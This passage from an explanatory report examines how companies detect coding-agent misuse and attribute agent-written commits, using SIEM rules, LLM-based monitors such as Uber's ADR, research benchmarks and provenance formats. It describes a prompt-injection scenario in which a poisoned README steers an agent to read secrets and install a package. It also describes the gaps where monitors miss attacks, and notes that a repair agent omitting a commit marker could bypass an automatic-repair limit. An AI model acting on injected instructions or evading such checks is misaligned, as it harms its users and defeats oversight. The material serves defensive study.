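Canale and Soulis admit that this is trivially true, so what matters is how closely ordinary software resembles an agent. The resemblance can be strong on a developer's laptop, where `npm install` downloads files over an encrypted connection and starts a shell to run install scripts. Agents also often run inside legitimate programs such as Node.js or VS Code, so checking who published the program doesn't help.

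The test compared four detectors. A narrow behavioural rule flags an interpreter, such as Python, that has an encrypted web connection and has started a shell. A broad rule flags any program that meets both conditions. A third detector checks program names against a list of known agents. The fourth, the researchers' own Agent Detector, combines behaviour with identity, for instance by checking whether the remote service is a known AI provider.

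The test ran on one Windows laptop, five times with ordinary user rights and five times as an administrator. It included 12 synthetic agents, most of which contacted real AI services with invalid keys, so no model ran. The nine harmless programs were three twins, five common developer tasks such as `npm install` and `git clone`, and a script that had inherited an AI-related setting. Three AI components that weren't agents, such as a lone MCP server, didn't count towards the error rates.

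The table gives the majority result over the five runs with ordinary rights. Precision is the share of flagged programs that were agents, and recall is the share of agents that the detector flagged.

| Detector | Agents found, of 12 | False alarms, of 9 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of program names | 0 | 0 | – | 0.00 |
| Narrow behavioural rule | 9 | 4 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Broad behavioural rule | 10 | 4 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
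| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Both behavioural rules flagged all three twins and `npm install`. Among the laptop's own programs, the broad rule correctly flagged Claude Code, but it also flagged VS Code and Windows Explorer.

Canale and Soulis acknowledge that Agent Detector's perfect score makes the tool look better than it is. They had corrected it after seeing its errors on some of the same cases, and it found two of the 12 agents in only three of five runs. With administrator rights, it found 11 of the 12. The sample is also too small to rank the detectors, because the 95% confidence intervals for precision overlap, running from 0.74 to 1.00 for Agent Detector and from 0.39 to 0.91 for the narrow rule.

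Agent Detector would probably do worse in everyday use than in its main test, because it scans once an hour, while the test scanned within seconds of each agent's start. Many AI services share internet addresses with unrelated sites, so the tool identifies them using the DNS cache, a temporary list of the site names a computer has recently looked up. The relevant entries expired within one to five minutes. In a six-minute test with agents that stayed connected, the tool identified the provider in 168 of 288 scans. It detected an intermittently connected agent in 15 of 40 scans. It missed an agent that ran for five seconds, one inside a Linux virtual machine and one that reached its model through an unknown relay.

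A detector that used more behavioural signals, such as the delay between a model's reply and the next command, might do better than the two simple rules, but Canale and Soulis leave that to future work. They also suggest a rule for continuous monitoring that raises an alert when a program looks up an AI provider's address and then starts a shell. The rule would catch short-lived agents, but they didn't test it.

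Agent Detector detects the presence of agents, not their misuse. Ada's company already knows that she uses Cursor. A session with the poisoned README and one with a clean README can contact the same AI service, start a shell and install a package, so identifying the service wouldn't distinguish them.

### Permitted actions and missing text

Ada has permission to do everything her agent did, so a rule that detects forbidden actions won't flag any of it. Security Today (2026) argues that the emerging risk with agents is that they may use their permissions in ways or on a scale that nobody expected.

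WWT, a technology reseller, illustrates the problem with an agent that reads a document, queries customer and staff databases, opens a ticket and sets up a cloud resource within four minutes. WWT overstates the limits of SIEM tools when it claims that no detection rule fires because rules watch single events, not sequences. Microsoft says that Sentinel's scheduled rules can find outliers in groups of events, and Sentinel also has a feature for detecting multistage attacks.

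A security team could therefore write a rule for WWT's sequence, but it is hard to know in advance which sequences are suspicious. Ada's agent also reads the settings, installs a package and pushes a commit when nothing is wrong.

The only evidence of a problem may be in the text of the agent's session. *ADR* (Li, Hu et al., 2026), which describes a detection system at Uber, gives the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise a ticket. The agent then reads the user's SSH keys, which can give access to other machines, and sends a web request. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software can record the web request but not the prompt, so an analyst can't see that the agent did something the user never asked for.

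Even if a SIEM tool collected the text, an ordinary rule could search it for a suspicious phrase but couldn't easily judge whether opening `.env` was a sensible way to "fix the database connection". Li and colleagues use language models to make this judgement, but the models also make mistakes.

### Events that never meet in one search

Two related events can fall into separate searches even if they happen close together. Suppose a rule runs once an hour and searches the previous hour, and the two events are 20 minutes apart. A third of the time, one search period will end between the events, because 20 minutes is a third of an hour, and no search will contain both.

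Running the same rule every five minutes solves this for any two events up to 55 minutes apart. Microsoft allows these overlapping searches, and warns that a rule leaves gaps if the time between runs is longer than its lookback period.

Records can also arrive too late for a rule to catch them. Sentinel runs scheduled rules on a five-minute delay to allow for late records, but Microsoft warns that delays differ between sources. The sensor that Li and colleagues describe collects agent sessions once an hour. If its records kept their original timestamps, a rule that checked only the last five minutes would miss most of them.

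*What Makes Agent Activity Harder to Detect* (Willbanks, 2026) argues that risk from agents develops over sequences too long for short windows to capture. Willbanks works for Exabeam, which sells SIEM software, and gives no measurements. Her argument fits the push at 14:30, but longer windows also match more harmless activity. Over a whole day, many developers will open a settings file, install a package and push a commit, so a rule that matched all three could flag much of the department.

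### A baseline that keeps moving

Comparing behaviour with past behaviour works best when the work stays similar. Microsoft says Sentinel's machine-learning rules typically train on 7 to 21 days of data. In three weeks, Ada might ask her agent to write tests, move a database and rewrite the deployment scripts, and each job involves different files, commands and services.

The agent's behaviour can change even if Ada's work doesn't. A new model version or an edited rule file could change it overnight on every laptop in the company. The SIEM system might then flag many developers at once, or add the new behaviour to its baseline after a few weeks. If the agent was already following a poisoned instruction during the baseline's training period, the baseline could include that behaviour too.

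Comparing Ada with her colleagues may not help much. Most of the MCP servers that Elastic found had only one or two users, so each user on those servers could be compared with at most one other person.

Kale recommends a 30-day baseline for each agent, covering the services it contacts, the size of its requests and its active hours. The sample rule raises an alert when the agent contacts a new service. The rule suits an agent that copies the same data every night, but a coding agent could trigger it whenever Ada starts a new kind of task. The rule also raises no alerts if nobody has updated the baseline in the past seven days.

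Neither Kale nor Willbanks measures how much a coding agent's behaviour varies from week to week. The problem is plausible, but it's hard to say how many alerts it prevents or causes.

### What better data would fix

Kale thinks the tools aren't to blame, because companies' logs already contain the data and nobody has set up searches for agents. That seems right for agents that run on servers under their own accounts, which Kale's searches find by name, for instance by the prefix `ai-`. But Ada's Cursor uses her account, so these searches would miss it. The server and cloud logs they cover also don't show which files Cursor read on her laptop.

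Hook logs could fill much of this gap. Elastic sells SIEM software, so it has an interest in showing that its product can handle agents, but it publishes its searches and others can try them. One lists every shell command an agent ran on a given machine. Another finds commands that download a script with `curl` and run it immediately, though it would miss Ada's `npm install`.

With similar logs, Ada's company could see the agent open the README and `.env`, install the package and run `git push`. If Ada continued the same conversation after her meeting, these events would all share a session identifier. The company could then write an agent-specific rule that flags any session in which the agent opens a credentials file and installs a package the project has never used. The rule could match events by session as well as by time.

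So a good part of the failure comes from missing data and shared identities, not from the SIEM software. But better data wouldn't remove every cause:

| Cause | What better data would change | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Shared account and process tree | Hooks or a separate account would identify most agent actions | Actions inside scripts, and agents without hooks |
| Authorised actions | Analysts could see which permissions the agent used | An attacker can still exploit a permitted action |
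| Missing prompts and tool contents | Analysts could compare the request with the actions, if the company collects the text | Someone, or another model, has to judge whether they fit |
| Separate systems and short windows | Session identifiers would link many of the events | Late records, and attacks spread over several sessions |
| Changing behaviour | The company could compare sessions with similar tasks, models and instructions | New tasks and models have little history |

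The judgement about authorised actions is probably the hardest to automate, because attacks are rare and harmless sessions are very common. The system that Li and colleagues describe processes more than 10,000 sessions a day. If a rule wrongly flagged 1% of them, analysts would have to check about 100 false alerts a day. Kale warns that teams learn to ignore a rule that keeps flagging normal work, and they could miss a real attack even if the rule flagged it.

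## How well does detection work once agent logs are available?

Suppose Ada's company now sends its SIEM her prompts and every tool call with its result, all under one session identifier. It still has to find the session with the poisoned README among thousands of ordinary ones. Companies and researchers have tried four ways to do this.

The simplest detection method is a fixed rule, which looks for a known pattern in a command, a path or a piece of text. Uber uses one in a hook that checks prompts for passwords and keys before they reach Cursor or Claude Code. The rule looks for strings that have the format of a known credential or seem too random to be ordinary text. Li and colleagues report that it flagged 212 different strings over hundreds of thousands of sessions, and that 206 were real credentials, a precision of 97.2%. They don't report how many it missed.

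Detection rules written for other software may not work for agents. King, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, recorded 4,047 agent sessions, some with staged attacks. They applied the default rules of Falco, an open-source tool that monitors Linux servers for suspicious activity. The number of rules a session triggered was barely better than chance at distinguishing attacked sessions from harmless ones.

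The second method uses a baseline, such as Elastic's for reads of credential files. Elastic doesn't report how often an alert based on it would be right. King and colleagues' data suggest that it would miss many attacks. Even on the operating-system measures that best separated attacked sessions from harmless ones, typical sessions in the two groups looked alike, and only the most extreme tenth or so of sessions differed.

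The third method trains a model on good and bad sequences of tool calls. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TrajAD*, took 31,742 correct agent runs and put an error into a copy of each, such as a wrong argument, a pointless loop or a step after the task was finished. Another language model then wrote the rest of the run as if the error had happened. A small model trained on these pairs detected errors with 82.9% precision and 82.5% recall. It identified the exact faulty step in 53.8% of cases, compared with 5.5% for the same model without this training.

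Finally, a language model can read the session and judge whether the agent's actions fit the user's request, as Uber's ADR system does.

### ADR at Uber

When Li and colleagues described ADR, Uber had been running it for more than ten months and had deployed it to over 7,200 machines, all company MacBooks.

Cursor, Cline (another coding agent) and Claude Code already store their conversations on the laptop, in SQLite databases or in text files with one record per line. ADR's sensor reads them once an hour and groups the entries into sessions, so each prompt is next to the recorded reasoning, tool calls and results that followed it. It also lists the laptop's MCP servers and installed packages. Each run takes about 0.18 seconds.

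This is easy on the laptop, but Uber found that leaked credentials had often left the company before an alert appeared, so it added the hook.

Detection has two stages. A triage model, GPT-4o in the published tests, screens everything and closes only the cases that look clearly harmless. A reasoning model, Claude Sonnet 4, investigates the rest. It can read the source code of an MCP tool, look up known attack techniques and check company policy. In Ada's session, the triage model would probably escalate the `.env` read to the reasoning model, which would compare it with her request.

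Li and colleagues tested ADR and three published detectors on their own benchmark of 302 tasks, which average 28.5 tool calls each:

| Detector | Attacks found, of 42 | False alarms, of 260 | Precision | Recall | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADR | 28 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.67 | $0.024 |
| ALRPHFS | 17 | 34 | 0.33 | 0.40 | $0.001 |
| GuardAgent | 9 | 30 | 0.23 | 0.21 | $0.012 |
| LlamaFirewall | 8 | 40 | 0.17 | 0.19 | $0.459 |

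The team that built ADR also built the benchmark, which makes its lead less surprising. The gap was much smaller on AgentDojo, a public set of prompt injection tests, where ADR found all 38 attacks and ALRPHFS found 32. Each raised three false alarms among 55 harmless tasks.

An average task took ADR 18.5 seconds. If real sessions cost as much as benchmark tasks, 10,000 sessions a day would cost about $240.

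The triage model saves money but seems to miss some attacks. When Li and colleagues removed it and sent everything to the reasoning model, recall rose from 0.67 to 0.81, which suggests that triage had dismissed about six of the 14 attacks ADR missed. The cost rose by 29%, or roughly $70 a day at Uber's volume, which seems cheap. But the change also added two false alarms among the 260 harmless tasks. At 10,000 sessions a day, that rate would give analysts about 75 more alerts to read daily.

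ADR did worst on permission abuse, where it detected one of five attacks. Five cases are too few to give a reliable detection rate, but this category includes misuse of access the agent already has, as in Ada's case.

The results from Uber's laptops were quite different from the benchmark results. Analysts judged 34% of production alerts true and 49% false. The other 17% correctly flagged activity that was harmless, mostly because Uber's security testers had caused it. Many of the false alerts came from sessions that analysed large codebases, which coding agents do routinely.

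Li and colleagues reply that the benchmark was not meant to mirror production, and that many of these alerts were cautious escalations of complicated sessions. That's fair, but an analyst still had to read each alert. They report neither the number of alerts nor an estimate of the attacks ADR missed at Uber, so ADR's recall in production is unknown.

### What the contents of tool calls add

ADR reads everything, while Elastic and Coder leave out part of the text. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) measured how much that kind of text matters, using 605 harmless and 3,797 attacked sessions from the RAS-Eval research dataset.

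One version of his detector used only metadata: the tool's name, a hash of the arguments and the length of the response. Another used embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) of the arguments and responses. He scored both by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random attacked session above a random harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

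| What the detector saw | Test tasks absent from training | Sessions split at random |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 0.640 | 0.898 |
| Contents | 0.891 | 0.992 |

The attacks mostly changed what was in the arguments and responses, not which tools the agent called, so the metadata barely differed.

The scores in the right-hand column are higher because a random split puts sessions of the same task into both the training and the test data. The detector can then identify a task from its tools and predict the label that sessions of that task usually had in training. This raised the metadata score by 0.258 without making the detector better at finding attacks. Ada gives her agent new tasks every week, so the left-hand column is the relevant one for her company.

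XGBoost, a simpler model that combines many small decision trees, did even better with the contents, scoring 0.975 on unfamiliar tasks. It found 92.7% of the attacked sessions and wrongly flagged 7.1% of the harmless ones. On ATBench, a second dataset with shorter sessions and subtler attacks, its score fell to 0.758 and it wrongly flagged 27.4% of the harmless sessions.

The RAS-Eval scores may be somewhat too high. All the attacks targeted one model, glm-4-flash, while the harmless sessions came from eight, and Zavrak accepts that the detector may have partly learned that model's writing style. Elastic's log falls between his two versions because it includes full commands and file paths. Still, the gap is large enough that a company that logs only tool names and sizes should expect to miss many attacks.

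A transcript's contents aren't enough to detect every attack. King and colleagues paired each transcript with a record of what the agent's tools did in the operating system. In one type of attack, a tampered tool read a credential and wrote it to a log file, and neither step appeared in the transcript. Ten detectors averaged an AUROC of 0.586 using the transcript and related data, and 0.976 using the operating-system record. For an attack that worked only through misleading text, detection was better with the transcript (0.906) than with the operating-system record (0.703).

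On attack types it wasn't trained on, XGBoost scored 0.750 with the operating-system record alone and 0.850 with the harness's telemetry added. That supports the earlier advice to keep EDR software alongside the telemetry. But King and colleagues ran every session in its own container and left agents inside editors, such as Ada's Cursor, to future work.

A detector can also learn a quirk of one agent program. Claude Code writes temporary files to `/tmp`, and one detector relied on counting them. Its score fell to 0.662 on sessions from another agent program, because many of those sessions wrote nothing to `/tmp`.

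### Harmless work that gets flagged

In *Temporal Attack Pattern Detection in Multi-Agent AI Workflows*, Del Rosario (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter language model to classify records of agents' work as benign, suspicious or malicious. The model answered 74% of multiple-choice security questions correctly. Del Rosario then gave it 30 records, half of them benign.

The model labelled ten of the 15 harmless records malicious, a false-positive rate of 66.7%, and the other five suspicious. One of the ten was an ordinary sequence of copying a repository, running tests, building the program and deploying it to a test server, which the model misclassified as privilege escalation. It labelled nine of the 15 attacks malicious and six suspicious. An analyst checking every record labelled malicious or suspicious would have had to read all 30.

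The test included only 15 harmless records, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 40% to 85%. Del Rosario calls the test records "real" in one place, but says in the limitations section that he evaluated the model on synthetic ones.

He blames the training data, which he estimates was 90% about attacks. That estimate seems inconsistent with his own breakdown, in which general helpfulness and factual accuracy make up almost a quarter of the examples. But the data plausibly included too few ordinary agent workflows. Telling the model that most workflows are harmless, with examples, changed none of the results.

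A false-positive rate also depends on which harmless sessions the researchers choose. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) describes a detector whose false-positive rate was first measured on sessions that contained poisoned text but where the attack failed. A follow-up used 4,360 ordinary sessions, in which agents looked up facts such as meeting times and drafted or sent a status email. The detector flagged every session in which the agent looked something up before sending the email.

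### From error rates to alerts

Elastic's hooks logged over 13 million events in two months, and nearly all of them were presumably harmless. A detector that wrongly flagged 0.1% of them would raise about 13,000 false alerts, or about 210 a day. If each took ten minutes to check, the security team would have 35 hours of work every day.

The detector could score whole sessions instead. Elastic doesn't say how many sessions there were, but 13 million events would make about 280,000 if each session had 46 tool calls, the average in *AgentLogs*. The true number may be lower, because one call can produce several events. Wrongly flagging 0.1% of 280,000 sessions would raise about 280 false alerts in two months, or fewer than five a day.

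But 0.1% of sessions is a much harder target than 0.1% of events. A session with 46 events gives an event detector 46 chances to be wrong. If its errors are independent, the share of harmless sessions with at least one false alert is:

1 − 0.999^46 ≈ 4.5%

Grouping the 13,000 alerts by session would therefore still leave about 12,700 sessions to check. Grouping helps more when many false alarms come from the same session, for example when a rule fires on every command of one unusual build. Otherwise, the detector has to use context from the rest of the session, such as Ada's request for help with the database connection before her agent opened `.env`.

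The detectors in these studies are a long way from 0.1%. Applied to about 4,600 sessions a day, their error rates would produce roughly these numbers:

| Detector and test | Harmless sessions wrongly flagged | False alerts a day |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical detector | 0.1% | 5 |
| ADR on its own benchmark, upper limit | 1.1% | 50 |
| ADR on AgentDojo | 5.5% | 250 |
| Zavrak's XGBoost on RAS-Eval | 7.1% | 330 |
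| Del Rosario's model | 66.7% | 3,100 |

ADR raised no false alarms in 260 tasks, but at 95% confidence its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 1.1%. To show at the same confidence level that a detector's rate is below 0.1%, a team would need about 3,000 harmless sessions without a false alarm.

The rarity of attacks also lowers precision. If a is the share of sessions with an attack, R the recall and F the false-positive rate, then:

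precision = aR / (aR + (1 − a)F)

In RAS-Eval, 86% of sessions contain an attack, and at that ratio the XGBoost detector's precision would be about 99%. If one session in 10,000 contained an attack, about one in 770 of the detector's alerts would be correct. Liu and colleagues got 82.9% precision on equal numbers of normal and faulty runs, which would drop to about 5% if only 1% of runs were faulty.

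### Attacks and well-meant mistakes

Suppose Ada asks her agent to remove old test orders from a database, and it deletes a table that also holds real orders. No attacker is involved, and the deletion looks like what she asked for, so a language model that checks actions against the request might well approve it. A fixed rule that flags every table deletion in the live database would catch it, though the rule doesn't take Ada's intentions into account.

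The studies mostly test for attacks:

| Study | What went wrong in the bad sessions | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| King and colleagues | Staged attacks through tools, files, web pages, prompts and memory | Attacks |
| Zavrak | Attacks from research datasets, mainly altered arguments and responses | Attacks |
| Del Rosario | Synthetic attacks and breaches of regulations | Mostly attacks |
| Li and colleagues, benchmark | Recreated attacks, plus some policy breaches without malice | Both, without separate results |
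| Li and colleagues, production | Most often, credentials shared by accident | Mostly mistakes |
| Liu and colleagues | Errors inserted into correct runs | Mistakes, many of them harmless |

Every recall figure for a session detector here comes from staged attacks or inserted errors. Uber's alerts are the only evidence from everyday work, and they can only be used to estimate precision. Uber's analysts counted leaked credentials as true alerts, so the 34% precision doesn't mean that a third of alerts were attacks. Li and colleagues say most kinds of attack were exceedingly rare.

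Liu and colleagues study the errors most similar to Ada's deleted table, but many of those errors only waste time, and the data include maths problems and simulated household tasks as well as programming. A model that can detect an agent cleaning the same object twice may not be able to identify that a table contains real orders.

Ada's company could test for such mistakes with its own records. It could collect the sessions behind changes that developers later had to undo, add a few thousand ordinary sessions, and count how many of each a detector flags.

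## How does a repository record which changes came from an agent?

To collect the sessions behind changes that developers later undid, Ada's company has to know which of its commits came from an agent. Git has no field for this, so teams have to add the information themselves, and most start with a label on the commit.

### Agent accounts and trailers

An agent with its own account can appear as a commit's author. According to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs*, Copilot's cloud agent is the author of every commit it makes, and the person who assigned the task is the co-author.

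An agent on a laptop usually commits under the developer's name, so the label has to go in the message. A commit from Ada's project might look like this:

```text
Author: Ada <ada@myorg.com>

    Limit requests to POST /api/orders

    Assisted-by: LLM [codegen, tests]
    Co-authored-by: Claude <noreply@anthropic.com>
    Signed-off-by: Ada <ada@myorg.com>
```

| Line | What it means | Who usually writes it |
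|---|---|---|
| Author | Ada wrote the change | Git, from the settings on her laptop |
| Assisted-by | A language model helped with the code and tests | Ada, or an agent following the project's instructions |
| Co-authored-by | Claude contributed to the change | Claude Code, unless the user has changed the trailer |
| Signed-off-by | Ada has the right to contribute this code | Ada, or git if she asks for it |

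Ada, her agent or her editor can add, change or leave out any of these lines.

The co-author line is also ambiguous. Apache's *"Authored by" and "Co-authored" tags*, an unofficial draft for contributors to Apache's projects, defines a co-author as another person who contributed meaningfully. Claude isn't a person, and a co-author line naming it doesn't show how much of the change it wrote. Commits by Copilot's cloud agent instead list the agent as the author and a person as the co-author, though that person may have written only the prompt. A search for co-authors would therefore find agents in some commits and people in others.

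`Assisted-by` avoids this confusion, but projects disagree about what should follow it. In July 2026, a proposed change to the Linux kernel's guidelines replaced a named Claude model with the general term "LLM". Ryabitsev (2026), replying on the kernel's mailing list, suggested adding the kind of help in brackets, as in Ada's example. He wanted to tell reviewers how the model had helped without advertising a product. However, leaving out the model's name makes an audit harder. If a model version turns out to write faulty encryption code, nobody can find its commits by searching for "LLM".

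Agents often label their own commits. In *doc: add AGENTS.md*, Sjors (2025) proposed a file instructing agents on the Bitcoin Core project to add `Assisted-by` lines naming the tool and model. In Sjors's experience, Visual Studio Code's agent mode "usually" follows such an instruction, and anyone who wants to hide their use of a model can edit the message. A missing label may therefore mean that no agent took part, that the model ignored the instruction, or that somebody deleted the line.

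### False labels from Visual Studio Code

A commit can also carry an agent's name when no agent was involved. In March 2026, Microsoft added a setting to its editor, Visual Studio Code (VS Code), that adds the trailer `Co-authored-by: Copilot` to commits containing AI-generated code. The setting was off at first. On 16 April, Microsoft merged a change that turned it on by default, according to It's FOSS's *Typical Microsoft!*. VS Code then added the trailer to some commits that people had written without Copilot. It did so after the developer had closed the message editor, so even someone who checked the message wouldn't have seen the trailer.

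Developers complained that this happened even when they had turned off Copilot's chat features. Microsoft reversed the change in version 1.119, according to TechRadar's *That is unacceptable in a professional development workflow*. TechRadar found it unclear whether Microsoft intended the behaviour, though the company seems to have accepted that it was a mistake.

Microsoft turned on a label that people hadn't chosen, and the editor put it on the wrong commits. The first mistake is mostly a matter of consent, but the second created false evidence. Version 1.119 doesn't remove the label from existing commits, and few teams would rewrite their history to delete one line of text.

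It still makes sense for the editor to add the label, because labeling then doesn't depend on the model following instructions or a person remembering to do it. But one error in the editor can mislabel commits in thousands of repositories. If a VS Code commit from that spring names Copilot as co-author, an auditor should look for a matching session before concluding that Copilot wrote any of it.

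### A project in which agents wrote everything

It is usually impossible to say how many agent commits lack a label, because nobody knows the true number. Lu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\*=RE*, describe an exception. They used agents to turn a long mathematical proof into code for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. The finished library has 126,367 lines, all generated by agents, and Lu and colleagues state that every commit came from a language-model session too. They then checked how many of the project's 2,778 commits showed this:

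| How the commit looked | Commits | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-named account | 464 | 16.7% |
| Person's account, with an agent as co-author | 324 | 11.7% |
| Person's account, with no agent named | 1,990 | 71.6% |

The labels identified 788 commits, or 28.4%. Anyone who relied on them would have concluded that people wrote most of the project.

The early agents ran in the developers' own terminals, used the git credentials they found there and added no trailers. Nobody was trying to hide them, but the team set up agent accounts and trailers only later. Ada's Cursor works the same way as those early agents, so her company could easily end up with a similar gap in its records.

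The team's usage records were much more informative. Lu and colleagues recovered records of about 30 billion tokens from their harnesses, with a model named for around 98% of them. The records lack token counts for automated jobs on GitHub between 1 April and 4 June, and they don't link tokens to commits. Even so, a company can probably find a good deal of unlabelled agent work by checking its harnesses' records.

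There is no reason to expect the 28.4% to hold in other projects. One project may have configured its labels from the start, while contributors to another may remove them because the maintainers dislike AI-written code. Horikawa and colleagues found agent signatures on 5.9% of commits in established open-source projects. If those labels were as incomplete as the 28.4% implies, the true share would be about 21%, but they may be more or less complete than that.

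Missing labels can also interfere with a project's safeguards. In Lu and colleagues' project, a repair agent could push a fix when an automated check or review found a fault, and put a marker such as `[claude-review-fix]` in the commit's first line. The system stopped making automatic repairs after five marked commits in a row. An unmarked commit reset the count, so an agent that omitted the marker could have exceeded the limit. A limit based on the account that pushed each commit would be harder to bypass, if the repair agent had its own credentials.

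### From a commit to its session

Since March 2026, commits by Copilot's cloud agent have also carried an `Agent-Logs-Url` trailer that links to the session's logs. The logs can help a reviewer find out why the agent made a change, which even a correct label doesn't show. For example, a reviewer who sees a strange exception in a rate limit can open the logs and look for the instruction behind it.

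GitHub calls the link from a commit to the agent's logs permanent. The link stays in the commit, but it is useful only while the logs exist and the reader has permission to open them. A company that expects to investigate old commits should find out how long GitHub will keep the logs, or export them.

The link is also ordinary text, so someone could copy the address of a harmless session into the message of a malicious commit. Reviewers should therefore check that the linked session's log contains the change. An enterprise can also compare the session with the `agent_session_id` in GitHub's audit log, which the commit's author can't edit.

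The feature covers only Copilot's cloud agent. Ada's company could get something similar for Cursor by having a hook add the session identifier to each commit message. But if she wrote half of a commit by hand, the identifier would still link the whole commit to the session.

### Attributing individual lines

A team needs a more detailed record to separate Ada's lines from the agent's. Developers already use the `git blame` command, which lists the last commit that changed each line of a file. But if the agent committed under Ada's name, `git blame` shows Ada for the agent's lines as well as her own.

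Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) is a proposed format for recording who wrote which lines. It is at version 0.1.0, published in January as a request for comments. A shortened record for Ada's file might look like this:

```json
{
  "vcs": {"type": "git", "revision": "a1f3..."},
  "files": [{
    "path": "src/orders/rate_limit.py",
    "conversations": [{
      "contributor": {
        "type": "ai",
        "model_id": "anthropic/claude-opus-4-8"
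      },
      "ranges": [{"start_line": 1, "end_line": 40}]
    }]
  }]
}
```

This record attributes lines 1 to 40, as they stood in commit `a1f3`, to an AI model. The contributor can also be `human`, `mixed` or `unknown`, and a conversation can include a link to the session.

To look up a line, a developer runs `git blame` to find the commit that last changed it, opens the record for that commit and file, and finds the range that contains the line's number in that commit. If a colleague has since added ten lines at the top of the file, today's line 52 was line 42 in that commit, and searching for 52 could give the wrong answer.

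The Agent Trace format is still quite rough. Its example records give their version as "0.1.0", but its schema accepts only two numbers separated by a dot, so a strict program would reject them. The commit identifier is optional, and a record without one can't be used for the lookup. The format has no field for a signature. It also leaves storage to each tool, so two products that support it may be unable to find each other's records.

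Git AI is an open-source extension for git that does specify where the records go. It works like this:

1. The agent edits a file or runs a command, which triggers a hook.
2. The hook calls Git AI, which links the changed lines to the agent, model and session.
3. When someone commits, Git AI attaches a git note listing which session wrote which lines.
4. A developer runs `git-ai blame` to see the agent and session next to each line.

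A git note is text that git stores separately and links to a commit. Adding a note doesn't change the commit's identifier, which is convenient, but someone can also edit the note later without any sign of it in the commit. An ordinary push doesn't upload notes, so they have to be shared separately.

Git AI relies on reports from the agents it supports, 14 at last count. Its developers reject guessing from the code whether an AI wrote it. Relying on reports avoids false guesses, but if Ada pastes in a function from a chatbot on a website, no hook reports it, and the lines probably count as hers.

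Line records also don't give a single measure of how much code an agent wrote. In an example from Git AI's documentation, a change adds 104 lines. Git AI counts 76 of them as AI additions but only 47 as accepted AI lines, so the AI share is 73% or 45%, depending on which count is used.

Git AI's `/ask` command has another agent read the stored transcript of the session in which the code was written and answer questions from it. Git AI describes this as letting people "talk to the agent that wrote the code", but that session is over, so the answer is a new interpretation of the log.

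### One line through a correction, a rebase and a squash merge

Suppose the agent writes 40 lines in `rate_limit.py`, including this one on line 12:

```python
LIMIT = 10
```

Ada commits the file in commit A, and an Agent Trace record and a Git AI note both attribute all 40 lines to the agent. She then notices that ten requests a minute is far too few, changes the number to 100 by hand and makes a second commit, B.

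`git blame` now shows B for line 12 and A for the other 39 lines, so an Agent Trace lookup for line 12 searches for a record for B. If Ada's editor wrote that record, it can describe the line as `mixed`, the category for AI output that a person has edited. If no tool recorded her correction, the lookup finds nothing, although the record for A still shows that the agent wrote the earlier version. Git AI also has a category for mixed lines.

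If 100 also turns out to be wrong, an investigator will need to know that Ada chose it. The label "mixed" is accurate but doesn't show this, so the investigator has to compare A with B.

Next, Ada rebases her work because colleagues have changed the main branch. Git reapplies her two changes on top of theirs as two new commits, A′ and B′. The new commits normally keep her messages, including any trailers. The Agent Trace record still refers to A, but `git blame` now shows A′, so the two no longer match.

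Cursor leaves how to handle rebases and merges to whoever implements the format. A tool could use the optional content hash to find the same block of text in a new commit. The hash covers a whole range, so it would match the agent's 40 lines in A′ but not in B′, where Ada's extra zero changes the hash. Agent Trace also works with Jujutsu, another version-control program, which keeps each change's identifier the same through a rebase.

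According to its own developers, Git AI moves the attribution automatically when someone rebases, amends or squashes commits. That would solve the problem on Ada's laptop if it works reliably.

Finally, Ada's team merges the pull request by squashing A′ and B′ into a single commit, S. `git blame` now shows S for all 40 lines, and the main branch contains no trace of the agent's original 10 lines. The trailers survive only if the new commit message includes them. An Agent Trace tool would have to create a record for S by combining the earlier records.

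If Ada squashes the commits on her laptop, Git AI can move its notes to S. But many teams use the merge button on GitHub, which creates S on GitHub's servers, where Ada's copy of Git AI can't run. Another program then has to write the note for S.

The investigator now needs the pull request to find A′ and B′, so a team that deletes the pull request's number when tidying up the merged commit's message loses an easy way to trace the commit to the session.

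### A signed statement about the whole change

None of these records shows who is accountable for the change or whether anybody reviewed it. Kainan and Hershman propose a signed statement that includes both. It uses in-toto, an existing framework for signed records of how software is built.

The statement's subject is the commit, identified by its address and git identifier. When Ada makes a change with an agent, the statement must also cite at least one session log by its location and SHA-256 hash. Every statement must name an owner and may also name reviewers.

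In Kainan and Hershman's example, Ada is listed as both the owner and the only reviewer. Listing her as a reviewer isn't false, since she supervised the agent, but her review isn't independent. A company that wants a second person to check agent-written code would need a rule that compares the owner and reviewer fields.

The proposed system has four steps:

1. A collector outside the agent's reach records each session.
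2. Once the commit exists, the collector stores the session logs and signs the statement.
3. Before a merge or a release, a gate (an automatic check) finds the statement for that commit. It verifies the signature, the commit identifier and the hash of every log, then applies the company's rules.
4. If the statement is missing or something doesn't match, the gate blocks the change.

On GitHub, a team can run the gate as a required check. Kainan and Hershman warn that the check has to report a failure when there is no statement, because GitHub also allows a merge when the result is "skipped" or "neutral".

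The records would also support searches in the other direction. If the MCP server that gave Ada's agent a list of routes turned out to be malicious, the company could search the session logs for the server's name, find the statements that cite the matching logs, and get a list of commits to inspect. Co-author trailers don't allow this kind of search because they don't name the tools an agent used.

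Squash merges cause trouble here too. Kainan and Hershman dismiss local git history as "noise" and prefer a statement about the commit that reaches the main branch. But they also want a gate that can stop a change before the merge, when the squashed commit doesn't exist yet. A statement that names Ada's original commit no longer matches after the squash. If the company waits for the squashed commit, the statement comes too late to block the merge, although it could still block the release. The company could sign one statement before the merge and another afterwards that cites the first.

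Kainan and Hershman don't report on the system in use, so there is no evidence yet on how often statements would be missing, or how developers would react when a missing statement blocked an urgent fix. Each statement covers a whole commit, and they leave line-level attribution, possibly through Agent Trace, for later.

### Commit signatures and an IETF draft

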